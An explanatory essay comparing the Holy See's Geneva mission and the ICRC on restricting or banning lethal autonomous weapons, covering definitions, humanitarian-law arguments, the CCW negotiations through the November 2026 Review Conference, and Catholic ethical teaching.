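# The Holy See's Geneva mission and the Red Cross on banning autonomous weapons

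## The Geneva talks and the standing of the two bodies

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church and, in international law, a sovereign that signs treaties and sends diplomats. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that visits prisoners of war, brings relief to people in war zones and promotes the laws of war. Both want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots, but they differ somewhat on its terms. In 2021 the ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and regulating the rest. The Holy See, long listed among the states that want a ban, proposed in November 2026 a moratorium on all autonomous weapons and a prohibition on some of them. Governments have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014, and both bodies take part in those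 talks, with different rights.

### How an autonomous weapon works

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The definition depends on those two functions, not on how sophisticated the software is. A drone that flies itself but waits for a pilot to pick the target and fire is not an AWS, but a sea mine that explodes under any hull with the right magnetic signature arguably is, although it has hardly any software.

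The Harpy is an Israeli munition for destroying air-defence radars. Before launch, its crew sets a search area and a target profile, a generalized description of the radar signals that count as hostile. The munition then circles over the area while its software compares the emissions its antenna picks up with the profile. When one matches, the munition dives on the source and explodes. Other weapons use cameras, heat sensors or radar, and their profiles may be a shape, a heat pattern or a speed of approach. When the software comes from machine learning, the profile can be something a network has extracted from thousands of images and that no engineer could write out as a list of features.

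So the user of such a weapon chooses a profile, an area and a period of time, but not the target itself. Which matching objects the weapon hits, and when and where, depends on what its sensors detect after launch. If the enemy has parked the radar beside a hospital since the crew made its plan, the crew may find out only after the strike. A soldier with a rifle can make terrible mistakes too, but he is looking at something when he fires. The wider the area and the longer the search, the more can change before the weapon strikes.

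Diplomats in Geneva, including the Holy See's, use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and it is disputed whether LAWS are a narrower class than AWS. According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, India, Israel and Russia insisted on the word "lethal" in 2021, while most delegations wanted to drop it because a weapon that does not kill can also break the law. The word stayed, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the expert group that conducts the talks, describes LAWS as combinations of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

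The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put a reading of the final wording on record in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, produced by speech-recognition software, the test is what a system is capable of doing, not its intended purpose or primary function. He also said that the exception for a "specific group of targets" covers a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. If they specify only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system is still one of the LAWS, and on that reading so is the Harpy.

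### The rules that the dispute turns on

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties to a war may fight, whoever started it. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns four of its rules.

Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature. Others become military objectives only through their current use or location. A school, for example, becomes one when troops take up positions in it and loses that status when they leave. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. They must call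 off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The fourth rule protects fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of action. Nobody may attack a person who is surrendering, in enemy hands or defenceless because of wounds, as long as that person does not fight or try to escape.

How well a target profile fits these rules depends on the target. A warship on the open sea remains a warship, but a profile such as "person carrying a rifle" matches both a fighter about to shoot and one about to lay the rifle down. The duty to call off an attack also requires someone who is following the attack and can still stop it.

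States draw opposite conclusions from this. According to Bruun's account of the 2021 talks, Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that compliance requires value judgements that people cannot hand over to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that leaving some tasks to machines may improve compliance. The argument about improving compliance is a serious one, since a machine does not panic or take revenge, and a more accurate sensor may spare people whom a frightened soldier would shoot. But it is strongest for weapons whose targets are easy to define in terms a sensor can detect, and surrender is hard to define that way.

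No treaty names autonomous weapons, so supporters of new rules also appeal to the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under its modern wording, in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, civilians and combatants in cases not covered by treaty are still protected by international law derived from "established custom, from the principles of humanity and from the ...". Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. Some read it as a reminder to states that customary law still applies where no treaty does, while others read it as making a weapon unlawful simply because it offends humanity and public conscience.

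### Three things a treaty could do

People who find the existing law insufficient use the word "ban" for quite different proposals. Two weapons help distinguish these proposals: the Harpy, which seeks out and attacks radars, and a small drone that searches a trench for human figures and attacks any it finds.

A full ban, as the term is used here, permanently prohibits every weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, including both the Harpy and the trench drone. A two-tier treaty prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts all the others, so its effect depends on which weapons it prohibits. If it prohibits those that target people, the trench drone is illegal, but the Harpy stays in service under limits on, for example, where and for how long it may search. In Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), 42 parties to the talks, not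 including the Holy See, called this approach "widely supported" and declared themselves ready to negotiate on it.

A moratorium suspends development and use while states negotiate. While it lasts, it can stop as much as a full ban, including the Harpy, but it leaves open what the final rules will forbid. A government can therefore call for a moratorium on the whole class and still expect a two-tier treaty.

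### The convention and its consensus practice

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. The convention itself contains few prohibitions. The main rules are in its five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A new treaty on autonomous weapons under the convention would be a sixth protocol.

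Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, is the favourite precedent. States adopted it in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely, and the ICRC (2026) cites it as proof that "taking action early pays off". The comparison has limits because autonomous weapons are a far broader class. Protocol IV covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their range-finders and target markers and gave up little they valued. The chance to act before autonomous weapons are used is also passing. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, mentions alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

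The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, which means that a decision passes if no party objects, so any one of them can block it. The practice also gives procedure great weight. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, reported that the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. The president had taken the chair on the understanding that the meeting would keep to that shortened format.

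States that lost patience with the CCW have twice negotiated a treaty outside it, on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty. Whether to go outside the CCW again is the main tactical dilemma for supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons, and it came up repeatedly when the parties met in September 2026 to prepare their five-yearly Review Conference. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of that meeting, Singapore's delegate argued that a binding treaty without the states that build and operate these weapons would hardly be effective. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against moving them out of the convention. Panama suggested looking at Article 8, under which a majority of the parties can have a conference called to consider a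 new protocol.

### A party and an observer

The Holy See acceded to the CCW in 1997. At the United Nations it is only a permanent observer, without a vote in the General Assembly, but it is a full party to the CCW. It can submit proposals in its own name, has the same say in decisions as the United States or Russia, and could in principle block a decision. It has no weapons industry and no army beyond the Swiss Guard, so it gives up nothing by supporting a prohibition and is free to argue from principle, while other delegations have arsenals to protect.

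The ICRC is an observer in the talks. Because it is not a state, it cannot join the convention or vote. Its standing comes from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, in which states gave it humanitarian tasks such as visiting prisoners of war, and from its recognised role as a promoter of IHL. At the September meeting it spoke after the last of the states, and it referred to its "role under the CCW's rules of procedure" when it offered them legal and policy expertise. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) is a commentary on the draft that governments were about to finish. States do not have to follow the ICRC's advice, and its proposals become law only if states take them up and no party objects. Delegations still quote it often. Austria, Panama and Cuba, for example, all cited the joint appeal for a treaty by its president and the UN Secretary-General.

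### From expert meetings to the decision of November 2026

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject and held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, which began work in 2017. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

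The GGE met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any previous year, to prepare recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference that December. Bruun reported that most delegations wanted "human control" as the standard, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those opposed to the term. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the discussions continued.

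Under a new mandate in 2023, the group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last clause kept everyone in the talks because it left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or only a declaration. The group then met formally for thirty days over three years. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final week, shows how consensus works on a text. Some delegations refused the word "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty. The chair feared that "should" would weaken duties states already have, so he removed the paragraph.

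The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report characterizes LAWS, requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, and includes measures to reduce risk and provisions on responsibility. At the preparatory meeting a few days later, nearly every delegation praised it, but many also listed omissions. Brazil regretted the absence of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier draft had contained. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland the loss of the passage on ethics. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. France said the report confirmed the two-tier approach, while Cuba regretted that it did not. The ICRC called the report a missed opportunity but a sufficient basis for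 negotiating a treaty.

Turkey had already attached a more basic reservation, joining the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and must not become the basis for a binding instrument.

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Reuters reported that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The parties agreed on a two-year mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the GGE is to draft an international instrument on LAWS in 2027 and 2028, and that the parties will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

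The two main opponents held different positions. The United States favoured non-binding norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, but in September it had asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and with subgroups on legal and technical questions, to spell out how existing IHL applies. Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, that these weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. At the conference, JURIST reports, Russia again maintained that existing IHL governs the technology. It also raised procedural objections, which according to Reuters forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

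Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both judgements have some merit. Elaborating an instrument is a more definite task than formulating elements of one, and several governments had feared a simple renewal of the old mandate. But the choice between a treaty and a declaration has only been put off until the end of the process, when consensus will again be required and states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

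## What the ICRC recommends and why

The ICRC first raised the subject of autonomous weapons publicly in 2011, and from 2015 it urged states to agree on limits. It did not say then whether the limits should be a treaty, a policy standard or just a set of shared military practices. On 12 May 2021 it settled the question. The ICRC (2021), in a short position statement with a longer background paper, asked for new legally binding rules and made three recommendations on their content:

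1. Prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. Prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those "designed or used to apply force against persons".
3. Regulate the design and use of all the others through a combination of limits. These cover the type of target (for example, only military objectives by nature), the duration, area and scale of use, and the situation (for example, only where there are no civilians or civilian objects). People must also supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

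Peter Maurer, then ICRC president, presented the position in the speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. He gave two reasons for wanting binding rules. They would clarify how existing law constrains these weapons, and they would add to the law where it falls short, particularly on ethics. The ICRC also welcomed softer measures alongside a treaty, including political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria on developing or buying such weapons.

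The recommendations stay close to military practice in 2021. Armies mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars, ships and vehicles, often from fixed positions and for short periods, with an operator watching. Apart from landmines, the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapon in use against people. But it thought this restraint was fragile, because turning a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one may take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine. Sentry guns at some borders already selected human targets automatically but needed a person to authorise fire, and manufacturers had begun to offer versions that fired without authorisation.

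### Unpredictable weapons

The case for this prohibition is mainly legal. Customary IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree. With machine learning, engineers may also be unable to say why a network reacts to one shape and ignores another, and some systems could alter their own targeting parameters during use. A lawyer reviewing such a weapon cannot then tell whether it is lawful, and a commander cannot limit what it does. Nobody can explain afterwards why it struck a particular person, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account.

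The ICRC makes this argument most fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025, revised that December. It likens using an opaque weapon to blind firing. It also discusses swarms, whose members react to one another and may together behave in ways that nobody designed. A commander could forecast such behaviour only as a range of probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough to direct an attack lawfully.

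The prohibition's scope depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". In one passage the ICRC worries about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after an attack has begun, but in its closing recommendations it names weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely examples, without that qualification. A narrow reading would prohibit weapons that keep learning during an attack, which few commanders would want anyway, while a broad one could prohibit most weapons that recognise targets with a trained network, even if the engineers froze the software and tested it for years. The ICRC asks that users be able to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", but it has not said how much certainty is reasonable, so negotiators would have to decide.

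### Weapons that target people

Besides its legal argument, the ICRC makes an ethical one here, that only human beings have moral agency, however sophisticated the software. If nobody deliberates about killing a person, nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised that person's dignity. Restraint is lost too, because a soldier, unlike the machine, may hold his fire even when the law allows him to shoot. The ICRC called the result "death by algorithm". This objection applies even if the machine makes no mistakes, so better sensors would not resolve it.

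The ethical argument may also apply to weapons that are not aimed at people. The ICRC acknowledged in 2021 that those who share the concern do not always say whether it rules out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. It drew its own line at direct targeting, where it finds the concern most acute. An autonomous missile could therefore still sink a warship with two hundred sailors aboard if its target profile described the ship. That line is hard to defend on ethical grounds alone, because the sailors would also be killed by an algorithm.

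The legal argument better explains the line between targeting people and targeting military objects. A warship's status hardly changes, but a person's can change within seconds, and not only through surrender or wounds. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC gave the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. His protection depends on his purpose, which a camera cannot detect. He remains protected if he wants to sell the weapons for himself, but if he is taking them to the enemy, soldiers may attack him while he does so.

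Surrender is no easier to recognise, because the law does not prescribe a single way to do it. Belgium and France, among others, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The user makes the last human judgement when activating the weapon, before knowing who will trigger it.

The 2025 paper also cites the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An army that released a swarm unable to recognise surrender or unconsciousness could expect it to strike many people who were already out of action. The ICRC said this may break the rule, depending on the circumstances.

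The ICRC uses the 1997 landmine treaty as a model for the form of the prohibition. States had tried fencing, monitoring and limits on a mine's active life, but most eventually decided that these measures were not enough for mines that a person sets off. They banned those mines and left anti-vehicle mines legal.

### Limits on the remaining weapons

The third recommendation follows from the ICRC's view of when an attack begins. Lawyers disagree about this, but the ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because no human decision is needed after that. The commander must therefore be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time until the weapon stops. That may be possible for a stretch of open sea over an hour, but nobody could do it for a city over a week.

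Each limit reduces the number of outcomes the commander has to consider. A profile based on an enemy submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but one based on the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over will also match trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Shorter missions over smaller areas leave less time and space for circumstances to change, and a cap on the number of strikes reduces the damage if they do. Supervision helps the army meet its duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC adds that an army cannot use its weapon's speed as an excuse to skip precautions. If another available weapon would allow a warning or a last-minute halt, the law may require the army to use that one.

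Between 2021 and 2025 the ICRC's wording became stricter on targets and locations but more flexible on supervision. In 2021 it used "such as" to introduce the restriction to military objectives by nature and the exclusion of places with civilians, making them examples. By 2025 it held that new rules must include both. It also asked for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible" and accepted a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism where supervision is not feasible. The flexibility matters because armies want autonomy partly for weapons that keep working after the enemy has jammed their radio links, when no operator can intervene.

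These limits fall well short of a full ban. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper of June 2026, describes the aim as "not to ban all autonomous weapons" but to prevent the use of the most unacceptable ones. The weapons still allowed would be much less useful in towns. For example, an army could not release a radar-hunting munition over an inhabited neighbourhood, even though radars are a permitted type of target.

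### What the expert group's draft kept and lost

In August 2026, shortly before the GGE's last session, the ICRC published its assessment of the draft report and supported keeping much of it. The draft prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack people could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also required the systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, set out specific measures of human judgement and control, and called for testing under realistic conditions. These provisions covered most of what the ICRC wanted on unpredictable weapons.

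But the draft contained no prohibition on targeting people. It also no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, as the chair's rolling texts of May and December 2025 had. The ICRC thought the draft good enough to start negotiations but said these two gaps significantly undermined it, and proposed a provision to fill each.

The first, numbered 35 bis, would prohibit in all circumstances the development and use of LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording follows the landmine treaty and suits a device that fires when somebody comes near. A further clause extends the prohibition to any system whose target profile otherwise represents people, such as a drone that searches for human shapes or faces from a distance. A profile describing a tank would fall outside both clauses, even with a crew inside. The other provision,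 36(b) bis, would restrict the use of LAWS to military objectives by nature. The ICRC placed it among the measures for human control, so it treated the choice of target type as one way people keep control of a weapon.

The report of 4 September did not include 35 bis. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting a few days later, the ICRC listed a prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons among the outstanding issues. The states very probably left out 36(b) bis as well, though the evidence is indirect. The ICRC did not mention that provision by name at the meeting, but complained that the report restated general rules of IHL without turning them into specific operational guidance. Maat for Peace, an NGO, was still asking for constraints on target type, area and duration.

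In August, the ICRC also told the meeting that the final text left out a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which had enjoyed broad support throughout the talks. Brazil complained that the final version had weakened the earlier language on prohibitions and failed to recognise that existing law already forbids weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. The three-year process ended without agreement on this prohibition, even though it is the ICRC recommendation that would require the least new law.

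### Whether existing law is enough

Russia opposes new prohibitions, arguing that IHL already applies in full to these weapons. This argument has considerable merit. The law applies whatever the technology, already forbids indiscriminate weapons, and holds people responsible for what they launch. The First Additional Protocol also obliges its parties to review the legality of every new weapon. The ICRC accepts that rigorous reviews should already produce many of the limits it recommends. If so, a treaty might add little for armies that obey the law, and other armies may ignore it.

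The ICRC replies that states do not agree on what the existing rules require. Turkey's reservation to the GGE's report is an example. Turkey is not a party to the First Additional Protocol, and according to the United Nations transcript, its delegate did not accept that the paragraphs worded with "must" express customary law binding on everyone. The delegate also said that the references to "control and human judgment" did not require constant direct human control. When governments read the same words differently, a legal review in one country can approve a weapon that a review in another would reject.

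That reply works well for unpredictable weapons, where a treaty would mostly spell out an existing prohibition. For anti-personnel weapons the ICRC needs a further argument, because it wants a categorical rule that many states do not find in current law. It points out that disarmament treaties have often gone beyond the general rules, restricting weapons whose humanitarian risks outweighed their military value even though not every use of them was unlawful. Whether to do so again is a political choice, and states that consider the present rules sufficient have consistently declined.

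### Whether precise machines would spare civilians

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that the weapons could be more accurate than soldiers and better at complying with the law. The ICRC rejects this comparison between human and machine because a person launches the weapon in either case. It instead compares people attacking targets they have chosen with people using a weapon that will find targets they have not specifically chosen. Autonomy then reduces precision, it says, because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit. Armies can also have better sensors and guidance while still choosing the targets, and Maurer stressed that the recommendations leave them free to develop both.

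This is a good answer to the claim that precision requires autonomy, but it does not prove that autonomous weapons always make things worse for civilians. If the enemy has jammed every radio link, the alternative to an autonomous drone may be unguided artillery, which could do more harm. In 2026 the ICRC added that the most technologically sophisticated conflicts of the day had brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. This is reason to distrust promises about new weapons in general, but it does not isolate the effect of autonomy.

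### Whether enemy soldiers are fair targets

The most direct objection to the anti-personnel prohibition comes from IHL itself. Enemy combatants are lawful targets unless they are out of action, and an army may shell a trench without seeing the men in it, even though a shell cannot recognise a white flag. If that is legal, it is not obvious why attacking the same soldiers with an autonomous drone should be illegal, especially where there are no civilians for miles.

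The ICRC reasons that a gunner chooses a particular place and time to attack and can judge the situation there, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon leaves those details open, so the weapon may select a man as he is trying to surrender. This difference is real for a drone that roams for hours, but small for one that an army releases for five minutes over a trench its observers are watching. The ICRC leaves room for such cases, since it concludes only that realistic situations without a significant risk of legal violations are "difficult to envisage". The law of surrender by itself is therefore a stronger argument for tight restrictions than for a total prohibition. To justify a prohibition, the ICRC also relies on the ethical argument and on what would happen to such weapons once they existed.

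In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC warned that autonomous weapons might be used beyond the battlefield. Police and other security forces could use them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A machine that fires on anyone matching a profile would probably fail that test, and a suspect is not a lawful target merely because of who he is. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists could also acquire or modify the weapons. A treaty would not bind criminal gangs, but it could reduce the number of factories making weapons they could buy.

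The record on landmines gives this argument some support. The ICRC reports far fewer mine victims since the 1997 treaty, but also says that military powers' reluctance to give up mines before their potential adversaries do has hampered efforts to eliminate them. It therefore wants anti-personnel autonomous weapons prohibited before armies develop them and come to rely on them.

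## What the Holy See asks for and why

In November 2013, when the parties to the CCW were deciding whether to discuss autonomous weapons, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then head of the Holy See's Geneva mission, supported a mandate to "start thinking about" the subject. The Holy See did not ask for a ban or a moratorium. *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013) was mostly about remotely piloted drones, which also worried him. He said pilots need training and enough time to reach a sound ethical decision, and did not always get either.

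He went further at the first meeting of experts in May 2014. According to the text in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi*, he asked whether well-programmed machines could truly replace people in decisions over life and death, and answered no. He also cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a reason to act early. He asked states only to examine the weapons together, though his argument comes close to a demand for a ban.

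### From prohibition to moratorium

The mission called for a ban in its next papers. In April 2015 it proposed prohibiting lethal weapons that could escape effective human control, even if they were not fully autonomous. A year later, in "Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", it asked the CCW to prohibit these weapons as it had prohibited others. That paper defined them broadly, as weapons able to identify, select and trigger action on a target without human supervision.

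Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, repeated the request in November 2018, calling for a "courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS" (Catholic News Agency, *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots*, 2018). By October 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, counted the Holy See among 30 states that wanted a prohibition. The legal scholar Diego Mauri notes this in *The Holy See’s Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which gives the fullest account of the mission's statements up to that year. Mauri took part in the mission's delegation to the expert group but wrote in his own name.

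In December 2021 Monsignor John Putzer, then in charge of the mission, instead asked the Sixth Review Conference for negotiations on a binding treaty and a moratorium on development and use until those negotiations were finished. The mission's paper for the conference, "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3), no longer had "prohibition" in its title. In Zengarini's report of the speech, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021), Putzer did not specify which weapons the treaty should forbid. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, made much the same request at the UN General Assembly in September 2023.

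The Holy See began using the language of a two-tier treaty in 2024. In March Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the present head of the mission, urged the GGE to discuss both prohibiting and regulating autonomous weapons. In August he called for a binding treaty and an immediate moratorium. Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, also supported identifying the systems that are "wholly or partially incompatible with IHL", so that states could set "prohibitions and restrictions accordingly". This wording implies that some systems would face only restrictions.

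The November 2026 paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, combines these requests. Its central sentence, quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, calls for a moratorium on all LAWS "with a clear and specific prohibition on those that target human beings". The prohibition also covers LAWS whose use can be expected to kill or injure people by accident, so it can apply to a weapon aimed at an object. The sentence doesn't specify what should happen to the remaining LAWS after the moratorium, but InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the treaty would regulate them, so the Holy See is asking for a moratorium followed by a two-tier treaty.

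Some coverage still described the Holy See's request as a call for a ban, and its diplomats have encouraged that reading. In New York, the Holy See (2025) strongly supported the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty "prohibiting lethal autonomous weapon systems" and did not mention a second tier of weapons to be regulated. But in another speech there, it described the weapons to be prohibited as those "that operate without human control or supervision". If that phrase is part of the definition of LAWS, a state could prohibit all LAWS and still regulate weapons that people supervise. The change since 2018 may then be partly a change of vocabulary.

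### Why a machine may not kill

The Holy See's reasons have changed much less than its requests. They start from the argument Tomasi made in 2014 that decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable". He accepted that soldiers may apply these qualities imperfectly in the heat of war. But most people are averse to killing, he said, and that aversion sometimes makes a soldier spare someone. A weapon has no such aversion. Once it has found a match for its target profile, Mauri explains, it will break off only if something else in the situation changes, such as a civilian approaching the target.

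Deciding whether to kill also requires prudence, which Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas understood as the virtue of applying general knowledge to a particular case. People acquire it through experience. In its 2015 paper, the mission compared the soldier to a judge, who has to interpret vague terms, fill gaps in the law, settle conflicts between rules and sometimes depart from the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit. The mission asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules. Proportionality raises the same difficulty, because it requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, which have no common unit.

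This part of the argument is the most dated. The mission was thinking mainly of software that applies explicit rules, whereas current AI models can interpret a vague rule and explain why an exception may be justified. They may still do this badly in a war, but that is a performance problem that a better model might fix.

The Holy See also argues that a machine is not a moral agent, however well it performs. Jurkovič told the GGE in 2017 that a machine is "only a complex set of circuits", for which a human being is "only a datum". He also warned against giving robots legal personality. According to Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), Balestrero called machines "objects and not subjects", which cannot think, feel, decide or be held accountable. On this view, even a machine that produced the same result as a conscientious soldier would not have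 exercised conscience.

If the machine cannot be held responsible for a death, somebody else must be. Tomasi warned of an "accountability vacuum" in which nobody could be held sufficiently accountable. The mission's 2015 paper was more careful, accepting that the authority who puts the weapon into action bears the final responsibility, under the old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. The danger was that he would blame a software fault or a jammed signal and, knowing he had this excuse, take less care to avoid civilian deaths. This is a serious practical problem, but states could reduce it by recording each attack and making commanders strictly liable.

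The Holy See concludes that lawful results are not enough. Tomasi considered an "ethical governor", software meant to keep a weapon within the rules of distinction and proportionality, and said it would not be sufficient even if it worked. Mauri illustrates the point with an autonomous weapon that kills an enemy combatant, respects every rule on targeting, and leaves no doubt about who is accountable. The Holy See would still object, because nobody deliberated about killing that person.

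A critic could reply that the commander did deliberate when he launched the weapon. And if machines cannot decide anything, as Balestrero said, it is not clear how anyone could hand a decision over to them. The Holy See can answer these objections if its argument is that a decision is missing. The commander decides to attack whatever matches a profile and the machine finds a match, but no person judges that this particular human being should die. The main disagreement is over whether every killing in war needs such a judgement. Gunners shelling a trench rarely judge individuals either, so that comparison is harder for the Holy See to answer than for the ICRC. In its 2016 paper, the mission wrote of discovering "the face of the other" in battle, a standard that much of modern warfare already fails to meet.

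The mission also argues from consequences, which requires no view about moral agency. Tomasi warned that a government that risks no casualties of its own will go to war more easily, and that others would soon copy the weapons, as had happened with earlier inventions "from crossbows to drones". The 2016 paper also warned of an arms race, the risk that hackers or terrorists take control of a system, and the fear of people who live under machines that may attack them. In 2026 the mission warned that opposing sides' algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict before anyone could stop it. These dangers depend on how widely armies use autonomy and how fast the weapons react, so they apply to weapons aimed at radars and ships as well as those aimed at people.

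### The 2016 conditions for human control

The Holy See has never objected to every automatic function in a weapon. In the 2016 paper it set out when human control over a partly autonomous machine is significant. Mauri summarises the test as three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A person supervises the machine and can at least call off a particular sortie, meaning a single mission.
2. The operator knows all the courses of action the machine might take.
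3. The environment is "perfectly circumscribed and known".

According to the paper, the last condition requires the operator to know the geographical boundaries of the area, the people and objects inside it, and all the events likely to happen there. The mission gave the example of an unarmed robot sent to make repairs in a nuclear power plant. The site is clearly marked, but if the robot can reprogram itself, nobody knows everything it might do there, and that alone makes it dangerous.

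Taken literally, these conditions are very demanding. The Harpy, the radar-hunting munition described earlier, would not meet the third, because its crew cannot know everything that will enter the search area while it circles. Supervision can also fail with an operator at the screen, since Mauri counts a system as autonomous if it works too fast for a human to react in time. That could include a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles, but he set aside weapons used against objects because he thought the Holy See was mainly concerned with the killing of people.

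In 2021 Putzer gave a looser account, asking for supervision that is "adequate, meaningful, and consistent". Adequate supervision preserves ethical principles and compliance with IHL. Meaningful supervision keeps the human person as the reference point for research, development and use, even where no specific rule exists. Consistent supervision ensures that the weapon can never contradict the purpose its human authority has set. This account is easier for other governments to accept but much harder to test. An engineer can check whether an operator can recall a drone, but not whether its developers kept the human person as their reference point.

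### What Francis and Leo XIV added

In a June 2024 address to the G7 leaders in Italy, Pope Francis asked them to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", starting with a commitment to greater human control. The address is best known for the sentence "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

The verb matters because Francis distinguished a choice from a decision in the same address. In his account, a machine makes technical choices among options, while a person can also decide, which means weighing values and the duties that follow from them as well as the outcome. Balestrero used the distinction in the GGE two months later to support its draft's references to human judgement. The distinction also helps with the puzzle about delegation, since Francis would forbid letting a machine's choice stand in for a decision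 that nobody has made.

Leo XIV put the argument into an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a papal letter that carries more teaching authority than a speech. In paragraph 197, extracted on the site of CCJR (2026), a network of centres for Christian-Jewish relations, he added that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible", which violates the principle that states may use force only as a last resort in legitimate self-defence. He called for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare.

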